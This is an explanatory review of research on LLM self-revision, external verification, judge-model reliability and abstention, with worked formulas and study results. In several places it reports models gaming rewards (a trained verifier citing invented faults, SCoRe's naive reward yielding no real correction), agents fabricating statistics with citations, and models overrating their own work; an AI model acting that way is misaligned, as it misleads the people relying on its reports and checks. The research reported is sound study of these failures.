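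More rounds of rereading don't remove the limit. If both rates stayed constant, accuracy would settle at r/(r + h), which is 93.75 percent in the example. It would rise towards that level if it started at 70 percent and fall towards it if it started at 95. In practice, the recovery rate probably falls from round to round because the model fixes its easiest errors first.

### Twenty-nine models, 82 results

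In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tracked recovery and harm in 29 open-weight models. The models answered yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), school maths problems (GSM8K) and questions about whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations (Corr2Cause). Not every model took every test, so the study covered 82 combinations of model and test.

One round of revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 cases. Losses were most common on BoolQ, where every model had started above 77 percent and accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases. Accuracy fell in 10 of 28 cases on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. In 45 of the 82 cases, accuracy moved by less than one point in either direction, but a few changes were very large. Devstral-2, a coding model, fell from 91 to 30 percent on BoolQ. Coin flips would score about 50 percent on yes/no questions, so the model must have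 reversed many right answers or written them in a form that the scoring program couldn't read.

Whether rereading raises a model's accuracy depends on its starting accuracy as well as on how often it corrects wrong answers and spoils right ones. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ both corrected 35 percent of their wrong answers. The 8B model changed 19 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose 25.5 points because it had started at only 17 percent. The 70B model changed just 5 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy fell 1.1 points because it had started at 89 percent.

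That gain of 25.5 points probably overstates what rereading can do. GPT-3.5 scored 76 percent on GSM8K in 2023, but many of the newer models in Zhang's study started between 10 and 50 percent. The conditions for the first answer, such as a tight length limit, may have lowered their scores. If so, the revision partly made up for a poor first prompt, the same flaw Huang and colleagues found in Self-Refine.

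The wording of the request also matters. Zhang gave 11 models the same first answers on BoolQ with five instructions, which ranged from keeping the answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it to changing it at any sign of weakness. All five lowered accuracy on average, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it the least. The more strongly an instruction pushed for a change, the more the new errors outnumbered the corrections.

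Revision helps on some questions and hurts on others, so a system could try to revise only where it helps. Zhang trained small programs, called gates, to make that choice from the first answer alone, using signs such as the model's confidence and whether the answer was in the right format. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 percent, while revising only what the gate selected raised it to 86.0. But on Corr2Cause, another gate blocked every useful revision, leaving Qwen3-Coder-30B at 56.1 percent when revising everything would have raised it to 83.7. For each model and test, Zhang also recorded a choice between never revising, always revising and using the gate. In 10 of the 82 cases, the chosen policy did worse than keeping the first answers.

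The figures for the gates are the least certain in the study. Zhang could not match every result to the settings that produced it, or confirm that every gate was tested on questions outside its training data, so some of the gains may be overstated. The figures before and after revision are more certain, but Zhang could recompute them from the original records for only two of the 82 cases. The models also ran under different settings, so comparisons between them are rough.

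### Answers that a model can check

A model is more likely to benefit from rereading its answer when the task contains the information needed to check it. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested this with SAT, a logic puzzle that asks for true and false values that make a long formula true. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only requires inserting them into the formula. Revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average across five models. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 35 to 65 percent and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97 to 100. No model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1 percent of the problems.

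Revision had quite different results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose from 11.0 to 13.5 percent, even though it changed 77 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, because it also corrected 12 percent of its much more numerous wrong answers. The model seems to have largely guessed again, and its accuracy was so low to begin with that guessing again could hardly reduce it.

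The researchers also had two language models score each kind of task in a broad reasoning test on how much reasoning it required and how easy its answers were to verify. Revision tended to help more when answers were easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65). On tasks such as recommending a film, which need little reasoning and offer little to check, revision had no effect or made the answers worse.

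A second look can also correct a consistent bias, such as a tendency to find fault too readily. In *LUCID* (2026), GPT-5-mini judged whether single steps in a chain of reasoning were sound and then reconsidered each verdict. Its accuracy rose from 79.0 to 85.7 percent, and a repeat on 5,000 other steps gave a similar gain of 6.2 points. Almost all of the improvement came from false alarms (sound steps judged faulty), which fell from 144 to 76 in 1,000 steps.

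A model rereading its own report can check whether a total adds up, whether a growth rate follows from two revenue figures, or whether the summary contradicts the body. But it can't tell from the draft alone whether a founding date is right or whether a filing mentions a strike.

### Revising or simply answering again

If revising an answer is just guessing again, a model should do equally well without seeing its first answer. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared revising with answering afresh, ten times for each of five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. On 709 multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, no model was significantly more accurate when revising, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly less accurate (80.9 against 82.9 percent). On questions about the order of events, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 1.8 points more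 accurate when revising. That gain is statistically significant, although the paper's text reports no significant gains from revision.

The models also predicted the star ratings of film reviews. For all five, revising an answer produced a squared error 8 to 29 percent higher than a fresh attempt did.

People who followed the same procedure raised their average accuracy on the mathematical questions from 83 to 88 percent and reduced their error on the film ratings by 18 percent. They were not experts, and only about 10 to 15 people did each task.

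Tao and colleagues argue that the models failed because rereading an answer without outside evidence cannot reduce a model's uncertainty about the truth. But the people in the study received no outside evidence either, and they improved. The SAT results are also hard to reconcile with this argument, because a formula already determines which answers are right and a solver only has to work them out. Rereading can therefore help by allowing more reasoning, even without new information. The argument is stronger for facts the model doesn't know, such as the contents of a filing, because reasoning alone can't supply them.

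Some of the damage also came from the instructions, which presented the earlier answer as another annotator's work and told the model to agree or disagree with it. When the researchers instead asked the model to change the answer only if it could identify a specific error, it revised the film ratings much less often and did less damage, though still some.

### Noticing an error and fixing it

To correct itself, a model has to detect a wrong answer and then replace it with a right one. Tao and colleagues found that models did detect errors on the mathematical questions, where they changed wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones. Accuracy still barely changed, partly because right answers can greatly outnumber wrong ones. At 83 percent accuracy, there are almost five right answers for every wrong one, so a model that changes wrong answers at four times the rate of right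 ones still changes more right answers than wrong ones. Changing a right answer lowers the score, while changing a wrong answer may only produce a different wrong answer.

The researchers then told the models whether each answer was right, without revealing the solution. Each question had four options, so a model that ruled out its first choice and picked at random would be right a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41 percent of its errors and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 37 percent. GPT-4o did no better than chance, and Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B fixed only 17 percent, often because they repeated their first answer or chose another wrong one. Much of the benefit came from the models now keeping at least 97 percent of their right answers.

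Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that three older models' ability to notice their errors was only loosely linked to their ability to fix them. GPT-3.5 recognised 82 percent of its wrong maths solutions as wrong but fixed only 27 percent. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10 percent and fixed 29 percent, presumably because it solved some problems correctly on the second try without noticing a mistake. Li also suggests that stronger models make deeper errors that are harder to fix, since DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate of the three, fixed the smallest share of its errors. That would make revision even less useful at high accuracy, but the evidence is thin because DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors, of which it fixed five.

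Failed corrections often repeat the original mistake. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models had to write new test items under a set of rules. Reflection raised the share of acceptable items, but about 85 percent of failed second attempts broke the rules in the same way as the first.

The format of the critique can also hinder self-correction. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, Zhou (2026) made the small model Qwen3-8B choose from five error types in a fixed format, instead of writing its critique freely, to help it find the root cause of its errors. In 96 of 100 first critiques, the model attributed the error to the formatting of its answer. It ultimately answered 38 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 50 percent when it wrote critiques freely, a difference just short of statistical significance.

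Even reliable outside feedback helps a model only if the model acts on it. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1 could use a link checker to test its web references, and 0.6 percent of its final links were dead. The smaller GPT-5-nano had the same tool but kept proposing links the checker had already rejected, and 7.5 percent of its final links were dead.

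### Training a model to revise

All of these loops rely on instructions to a finished model, but developers can also train a model to revise well. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* with a method called SCoRe. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results. They found that the obvious approach, rewarding the model when its second answer is right, teaches it to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged, which earns a high reward without any correction.

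SCoRe avoids this by training in two stages. The first stage rewards the model for good second answers while keeping its first answers close to what they were before training, so that there are still errors to correct. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for changing a wrong answer to a right one, with a matching penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition maths problems. The paper gives recoveries and spoiled answers as shares of all problems. The two rates, calculated from those figures, are recoveries as a share of wrong first answers and spoiled answers as a share of right first answers.

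| | First answer | Second answer | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Self-Refine loop, no training | 52.8% | 51.8% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| After SCoRe training | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Revision lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward, mainly because the model learned to leave right answers alone. If the trained model kept fixing wrong answers and spoiling right ones at the same rates, revision would stop helping at an initial accuracy of about 86 percent, and at 95 percent it would lower accuracy by 1.5 points. Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one round of revision, so later rounds may work less well.

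*ScRPO*, a later method by Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), trains models on their own past mistakes. It had two small models analyse solutions they had got wrong, and rewarded the analysis if it led to a right answer. Average accuracy on five maths tests rose by 6.0 and 3.2 points. The work on mistakes accounted for 2.3 and 1.4 of those points, and ordinary reinforcement learning for the rest. Merely telling the same models to check their answers added 0.4 points for one and nothing for the other.

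Reasoning models seem to include this kind of revision in a single response, often reaching an answer and going back over it before they reply. But in *First Try Matters* (2025), a study of eight such models, more than 90 percent of these checks left the first answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. The models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where checks would have been more useful. Most of their accuracy came from the reasoning that led to the first answer.

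### The newest models

Most of this evidence comes from small models or from models that are one to three years old. The strongest model tested is probably Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and none of the tests included GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. They also didn't cover long agent runs, in which a model would have to reread dozens of its own steps.

Revision raises the accuracy of some more recent models and lowers that of others, mostly by small amounts. Tao and colleagues found that it lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on the mathematical questions from 84.2 to 83.1 percent and GPT-5-mini's from 96.8 to 96.4 percent. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gained 1.4 points on the open-ended questions of the reasoning test that Stav and colleagues used. It corrected only about 9 percent of its wrong answers but changed just 0.5 percent of its right answers to wrong ones.

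That harm rate is far lower than those of most older models, which makes revision worthwhile even for a model that is already right 81 percent of the time. If newer models change right answers to wrong ones even less often, rereading could help at higher levels of initial accuracy than it used to. At Gemini's rates, the gain would disappear at an initial accuracy of about 95 percent.

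## What does a check gain from evidence outside the model?

An outside verifier can be a program, a model or a whole procedure. It can use evidence that the agent's draft lacks, such as the manufacturer's filing. The table ranks four kinds of check by how much passing each one establishes.

| Check | Example from the filings report | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
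| Exact test by a program | Does the link open? Does the growth rate follow from the two revenues? | The tested property holds | Everything the program did not test |
| Comparison with a source | Does the filing give revenue of $440 million? | A passage supports the claim | The source itself, or the choice of passage |
| Judgement by a second model | Does another model find the report sound? | Another model sees no fault | Anything both models get wrong |
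| Agreement among repeated answers | Does the model give the same figure ten times? | The model answers consistently | Any mistake it makes consistently |

Real systems mix these checks. For example, when a program retrieves a source, a model usually decides whether the source supports the claim.

### Exact tests

A program can test a citation by requesting the web page. If the page doesn't open, the program can look for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. An archived copy means the page once existed, but if there is none, the link was probably invented. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that 3 to 13 percent of the links from ten models and agents were dead and had no archived copy, though some of those pages may have existed because the archive is incomplete. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given this link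 checker as a tool, its share of dead links fell from 6.1 to 0.1 percent.

The link checker confirms only that a page exists. If an agent cites the manufacturer's real annual filing as evidence of a strike that the filing never mentions, the link still passes. Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026), a practitioner's guide to checking AI agents, overlooks this problem in one place. It says that for agents that document old software, checking that everything they mention exists in the code proves "no hallucinations", but an agent can name a real module and describe it wrongly.

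Software tests have the same limit, and it matters more as models improve. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared the original tests of a coding benchmark with a later, more thorough set. The original tests passed 1.5 percent of the incorrect programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31 percent of those written by GPT-4o. Stronger models presumably make subtler mistakes, so a developer who switches to a better model can't assume the old tests will catch as large a share of its errors.

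The strictest exact tests are proof checkers such as Lean, which verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) notes that even mature proof checkers have had bugs that let invalid proofs through. They also can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

### Checking one paragraph claim by claim

Suppose the agent's report contains this paragraph: "Revenue rose by 10 percent, from $400 million to $440 million. Profit fell because of a strike. Competitors grew by 15 percent, so the company is losing ground." The first two sentences cite the annual filing and the third cites nothing. A claim checker would work through it in four steps:

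1. **Split.** The checker separates the paragraph into statements that can be right or wrong on their own, such as the revenue in each year, the fall in profit and its cause. Each statement has to make sense alone, so "revenue" becomes "the manufacturer's total revenue in the latest financial year".
2. **Retrieve.** For each statement, it opens the cited source, or searches for one, and picks out the relevant passage.
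3. **Judge.** A model compares the statement with the passage. The filing gives revenue of $480 million, which contradicts the report. It confirms the fall in profit but doesn't mention a strike, so that cause is unsupported, though it may be true.
4. **Revise.** The agent corrects the revenue and removes the strike. It also has to change the growth rate to 20 percent and reverse the conclusion about competitors, because both depended on the wrong figure.

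Each step can fail. If the checker drops the word "total" when it splits the paragraph, it may retrieve the table for the largest division, find $440 million there and approve the error. If it edits only the statements that failed the check, the report may pair the correct revenues with the wrong growth rate.

Three earlier methods contain parts of this procedure. CRITIC (2023) let a model use tools such as a search engine before revising its answer. In Chain-of-Verification (2023), the model wrote questions about its draft and answered them separately, so that errors in the draft would not carry over. The model used no outside sources. SAFE (2024) split long answers into single facts and had a model check each one with web searches.

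### Do the cited pages support the claims?

Deep-research agents search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested such agents with 14 models. A program matched each claim to its citation and fetched the cited page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows six of the models.

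| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Citations almost always lead to a working page about the right subject, but that is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. More searching lowered the share of cited claims that had support. For GPT-5.4, the share fell from 79 percent with at most two tool calls to 17 percent with up to 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80 to 58 percent. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources.

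An unsupported claim may still be true. The judge failed a claim if the cited page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left it uncertain. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so it may have checked some claims against pages the model hadn't taken them from.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for where reports lose their support. They studied three open-source systems in which a searcher agent finds and summarises pages, a researcher agent turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator agent writes the final report. Of the claims that needed a citation, the cited sources supported 58.7 percent in Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5 percent in MS-Agent and 7.1 percent in TrajectoryKit (a measure called citation recall).

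Each error was traced back from the final report to the agent that introduced it, by comparing each agent's output only with the material that agent had received. In AI-Q, 84.7 percent of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31 percent of all AI-Q's final errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation problems, such as a true statement whose source had been dropped. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model, and 95 percent of its errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a page that didn't contain it. A model also made these judgements, and it matched human labels on 76 percent of 50 sampled sentences.

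Agents made the fewest mistakes when they worked on one document at a time. In AI-Q, 3.8 percent of extracts from single pages were faulty, compared with 62 percent of sentences that summarised all the results of a search. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave the orchestrator the extracts instead of the researcher's notes, and citation recall on 50 queries rose from 64.5 to 69.7 percent. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall almost as much, to 69.6 percent. The standard errors were three to four points, so either gain could be partly due to chance.

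### Why many flags are false alarms

A firm can't judge how reliable a verifier's flags are from its catch rate alone. In *Good Parenting is all you need*, Kwartler, Berman and Aqrawi (2024) had models write blog posts about Flipfloppidy, a fictitious Danish artist, and had other models review the posts. Llama 3 70B flagged the artist as invented 98 percent of the time, and the smaller Mixtral did so 55 percent of the time. The test included no posts about real artists, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have scored 100 percent.

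Suppose 10 percent of an agent's outputs are wrong, and a verifier flags 80 percent of the wrong outputs and 10 percent of the right ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, 100 are wrong and the verifier flags 80 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 right ones. So 80 of the 170 flags, or 47 percent, are correct. Of the 830 outputs that pass, 20, or 2.4 percent, are wrong.

In general, if e is the share of wrong outputs, d the share of wrong outputs that the verifier flags and f the share of right outputs that it flags, then

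justified flags = e × d / (e × d + (1 − e) × f)

errors among passed outputs = e × (1 − d) / (e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × (1 − f)).

The table applies the same verifier to better and worse agents.

| Outputs wrong before the check | Flags that are justified | Passed outputs still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 77% | 8.7% |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 2% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% |

The better the agent, the larger the share of flags that are false alarms. In the 10 percent case, an agent that rewrites everything the verifier flags risks spoiling 90 right outputs to fix 80 wrong ones, so the recovery and harm rates of revision matter here as well. If the verifier flagged only 1 percent of the right outputs, 90 percent of its flags would be justified.

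*Opt-Verifier* (2026) reports results for two verifiers in a system that turns optimisation problems into equations. They caught between 67 and 95 percent of errors, depending on the type of error, and between 75 and 97 percent of their flags were justified. The share of justified flags would be lower on work with fewer errors than the test.

False alarms can make a system worse. Iyengar examined a coding agent that solved 32.5 percent of its tasks on the first attempt. When a model rejected the solutions it rated more likely wrong than right, the share of tasks solved fell to 25.1 percent, because the model rejected some correct solutions and the agent had no second attempt.

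If the agent keeps trying until an answer passes, it will eventually have something to submit, but Iyengar's formula implies that more attempts don't make the passing answer more accurate. With the verifier in the example, a passing answer is right 97.6 percent of the time on a question the agent gets right in nine attempts out of ten, but only a third of the time on a hard question it gets right once in ten.

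### When the second model makes the same mistakes

A second verifier that also catches 80 percent of errors would leave only four of the remaining 20 if its mistakes were independent of the first verifier's, but all 20 if it missed exactly the same errors. The independent verifier would also raise the number of correct outputs flagged from 90 to 171.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this, since good models would agree on the true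 answer and both be marked wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Different models' errors also correlate outside multiple-choice tests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

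Shared mistakes weaken a panel of judges. Iyengar studied eight language models that had judged answers to competition maths problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight models. Replacing a single judgement with the majority of nine randomly chosen ones raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 51 to 53 percent, because a majority vote favours whichever verdict is already more common. On a set of hard science questions, where the judges less often accepted the same wrong answers, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

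The results are more encouraging when a judge can see the evidence. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave models an agent's output and one specific requirement, and asked whether the output met it. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on met requirements and its accuracy on unmet ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 94.7 percent on research reports, about the same as individual human annotators. GPT-5.4 had the best score on records of coding agents, 89.4 percent. Those records were about seven times as long as the reports.

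The errors of three leading judge models overlapped by only 16 percent on research reports and 21 percent on coding. If overlap means the errors two judges shared as a fraction of all the errors either made, independent judges of this quality would overlap by roughly 4 and 7 percent. So the errors were correlated, but a second judge could have caught most of the first one's mistakes. Asking the same judge several times helped less, and the benefit mostly ended after three to five votes, since repeated votes can't remove a mistake that a model makes every time.

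When checking the filings report, a second model that relies on what it learned about the company in training may repeat the agent's error. The same model is much more likely to detect the error if it is given the filing, which shows revenue of $480 million. A program that looks the figure up in a database doesn't rely on a model's recall.

### Generating and checking proofs

Models often produce a right answer somewhere among many attempts, but recognising it is difficult. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) pooled the attempts of all the systems on the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench V2, a test of computer tasks, and found at least one successful attempt for 98.9 percent of the tasks. Majority voting identifies only some of these right answers. Iyengar reports that a small Llama model found the right answer at least once for 98 percent of a set of competition maths problems, while its most common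 answer was right for about 43 percent.

Two systems in 2025 showed how much a good check can improve a model's results in mathematics. Huang and Yang (2025) tested one of them on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which require complete proofs, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. A model wrote a proof and improved it once. The same model, given different instructions, then checked the proof step by step and listed its errors and gaps. The model revised the proof in response, and the cycle repeated. The pipeline accepted a proof only after it passed five checks.

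The pipeline solved five of the six problems whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. When the models instead wrote 32 solutions to each problem and picked the best themselves, they scored 32, 21 and 38 percent. Huang and Yang did not measure the verifier's accuracy, but the rule of five checks explains part of the pipeline's success. With the verifier from the earlier example, a wrong proof would pass five independent checks about three times in 10,000. A right proof would pass 59 percent of the time, and the pipeline could try again if it failed. An error that the verifier never notices would still get through.

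In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model, the verifier, to check proofs. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as sound, slightly flawed or fundamentally flawed, and the verifier was rewarded for matching their scores. But it could get the full reward by correctly giving a bad proof a low score while citing faults it had made up. The researchers trained a second model to judge whether the reported faults existed. Adding its judgement to the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by the second model, from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1.

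The verifier was then used to train a model that writes proofs. Before this training, the model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The training rewarded it for reporting errors in its proofs as well as for writing good ones. For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best ones until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Human experts graded the results. The system solved five of the six Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human scored 90.

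Neither system looked anything up. Both essentially had a model reread its own work. Rereading often fails to catch factual errors, but it can work for proofs because a proof contains what a reader needs to check it. Each step has to follow from earlier ones, and one faulty step is enough to reject the proof.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports completing a million-step task by correcting errors at every step. Without correction, a system that is 99.9 percent accurate per step has practically no chance of completing a million steps without an error.

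Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the researchers made fresh calls to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, and gave it only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. They kept collecting answers until one had come up three more times than any other. They discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

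If p is the chance that a single answer is right, and it competes with only one wrong answer, then the right answer wins with a lead of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ).

When p is 99.9 percent, a two-vote lead leaves about one error per million steps, so the whole task would succeed about 35 percent of the time. A three-vote lead reduces that to about one error per billion steps and raises the chance of success to 99.9 percent. The actual run finished with no errors.

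The formula assumes that repeated answers fail independently, which was not quite true. The first two answers for a move were both wrong more often than expected by chance, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding confused answers removed some of these shared errors.

Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. Suppose the manufacturer was founded in 1971, but a model gives that date in 40 percent of its answers and 1962 in the other 60 percent. If voting continues until one date leads by three votes, the wrong date wins 77 percent of the time, so the model becomes more consistent but its accuracy falls from 40 to 23 percent.

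### Why factual reports are harder to check

In the puzzle, the position and the strategy determine the next move, and a program can immediately check whether two answers match. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps. They leave open-ended work, in which a model must make its own plan, to future research, because its steps may involve uncertainty that voting cannot remove.

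An agent that writes a report on a company has to decide what to look for and where. The evidence is outside the report, so a checker has to find the right passage before it can judge a claim. Two good answers may use different words or stress different causes, so counting matching answers requires another model to decide which ones agree. Sources can also contradict one another or be wrong.

A program can still check some parts of such a report, like revenue figures and growth rates, as easily as a move in the puzzle. Establishing that a strike caused the fall in profit is much harder, even if the filing mentions the strike. And a checker that goes through the report claim by claim will miss a major lawsuit that the filing discloses but the report omits.

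## When should an agent stop and ask a person?

After checking an output, an agent can act on it, for example by putting a revenue figure in a report. It can also abstain, by leaving the figure out and saying that it couldn't establish it, or hand the case to a person, which engineers call escalation. The agent chooses separately for each output, so it might state the revenue, leave out the cause of the fall in profit, and ask an analyst whether to count a division that the company has since sold.

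The best choice depends on the kind of uncertainty as well as the amount. Lin and colleagues point out that an agent should ask the user when a request is ambiguous, but search or hand over the task when a fact is missing. A confidence score for the finished run comes too late if the agent has already paid out a refund, so the agent needs to estimate during the run whether intervening at that point would change the outcome.

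A simple rule is that the agent acts only when confidence in an output reaches a fixed confidence threshold, and otherwise abstains or asks a person. This works only if wrong outputs tend to get low confidence scores and the system actually holds back when the score is low.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces guessing partly to how models learn and partly to how developers grade them.

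During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. It can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday is missing from the text, the model can only produce a plausible date. When asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates.

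The formal argument compares writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. A model can act as a judge by accepting every statement to which it assigns a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (valid statements / invalid statements) − miscalibration.

The last two terms are usually small. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, and pretraining tends to make a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. Nobody can reliably judge whether a date is someone's birthday if they have never seen that birthday, so the error rate in judging is high, and the error rate in writing must be high too.

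For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a model's error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This is because when many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. This way of estimating what is missing goes back to Alan Turing. The model should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times.

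This limit does not apply to finished systems, since later training can teach a model to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a fixed database of answers would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to any question outside the database. An agent can also look up a birthday, but it still has to decide what to do when the search finds nothing.

Kalai and colleagues also argue that most tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as simply right or wrong, and developers use such scores to choose between models.

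This shows that developers have a reason to build models that guess, but not how much of the guessing comes from the grading. Some developers evidently resist the incentive, since two Gemini 4 models rarely guessed on AA-Omniscience.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a confidence target, t, and grade accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect

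p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is zero when p equals t and positive when p is higher, so answering pays only above the target.

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

The 2025 paper's penalty of 2 for the 75 percent target is a misprint. With a 95 percent target, one wrong answer cancels 19 right ones. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) restates the rule as points lost from a perfect score, where declining loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1/(1 − t), which is 20 points at 95 percent.

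The penalty for wrong answers can change whether a safeguard seems worth having. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple safeguard on 4,326 short factual questions in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of the paper. The model answered each question twice and declined if it judged the two answers inconsistent. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49 to 42 percent, so the safeguard would look harmful on an ordinary leaderboard. When each wrong answer lost one point, however, the score rose from 5 to 28 points per 100 questions. Those figures imply that the safeguard removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions.

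### Do models respond to the stakes?

Kalai and colleagues also told the models the penalty for wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all declined more often as the target rose, but not often enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at targets of 75 and 90 percent, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models responded even less to penalties for wrong answers. They tested ten models with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points and asked for a confidence rating alongside each decision on whether to answer. On the hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the models still answered almost everything, even when the penalty was 100 points. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

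The researchers then had a program, rather than the models, decide when to decline. It discarded any answer for which the model's stated confidence was below the threshold that the penalty implied. On a scale where declining everything scores 0, this raised GPT-5-mini from −0.54 to −0.09 at penalties of 10 or more. All ten models improved but still scored below zero, because many wrong answers came with very high confidence. Gemini 3 Flash reported an average confidence of 89 percent on these questions, and its ratings differed from its actual accuracy by about 50 points on average.

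The two studies used different models, questions and wording, any of which could explain why only one found a clear response. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews other experiments in which the way a prompt offered the option to decline mattered more than the size of the penalty. In one, telling the model to abstain changed its behaviour more than increasing the penalty did.

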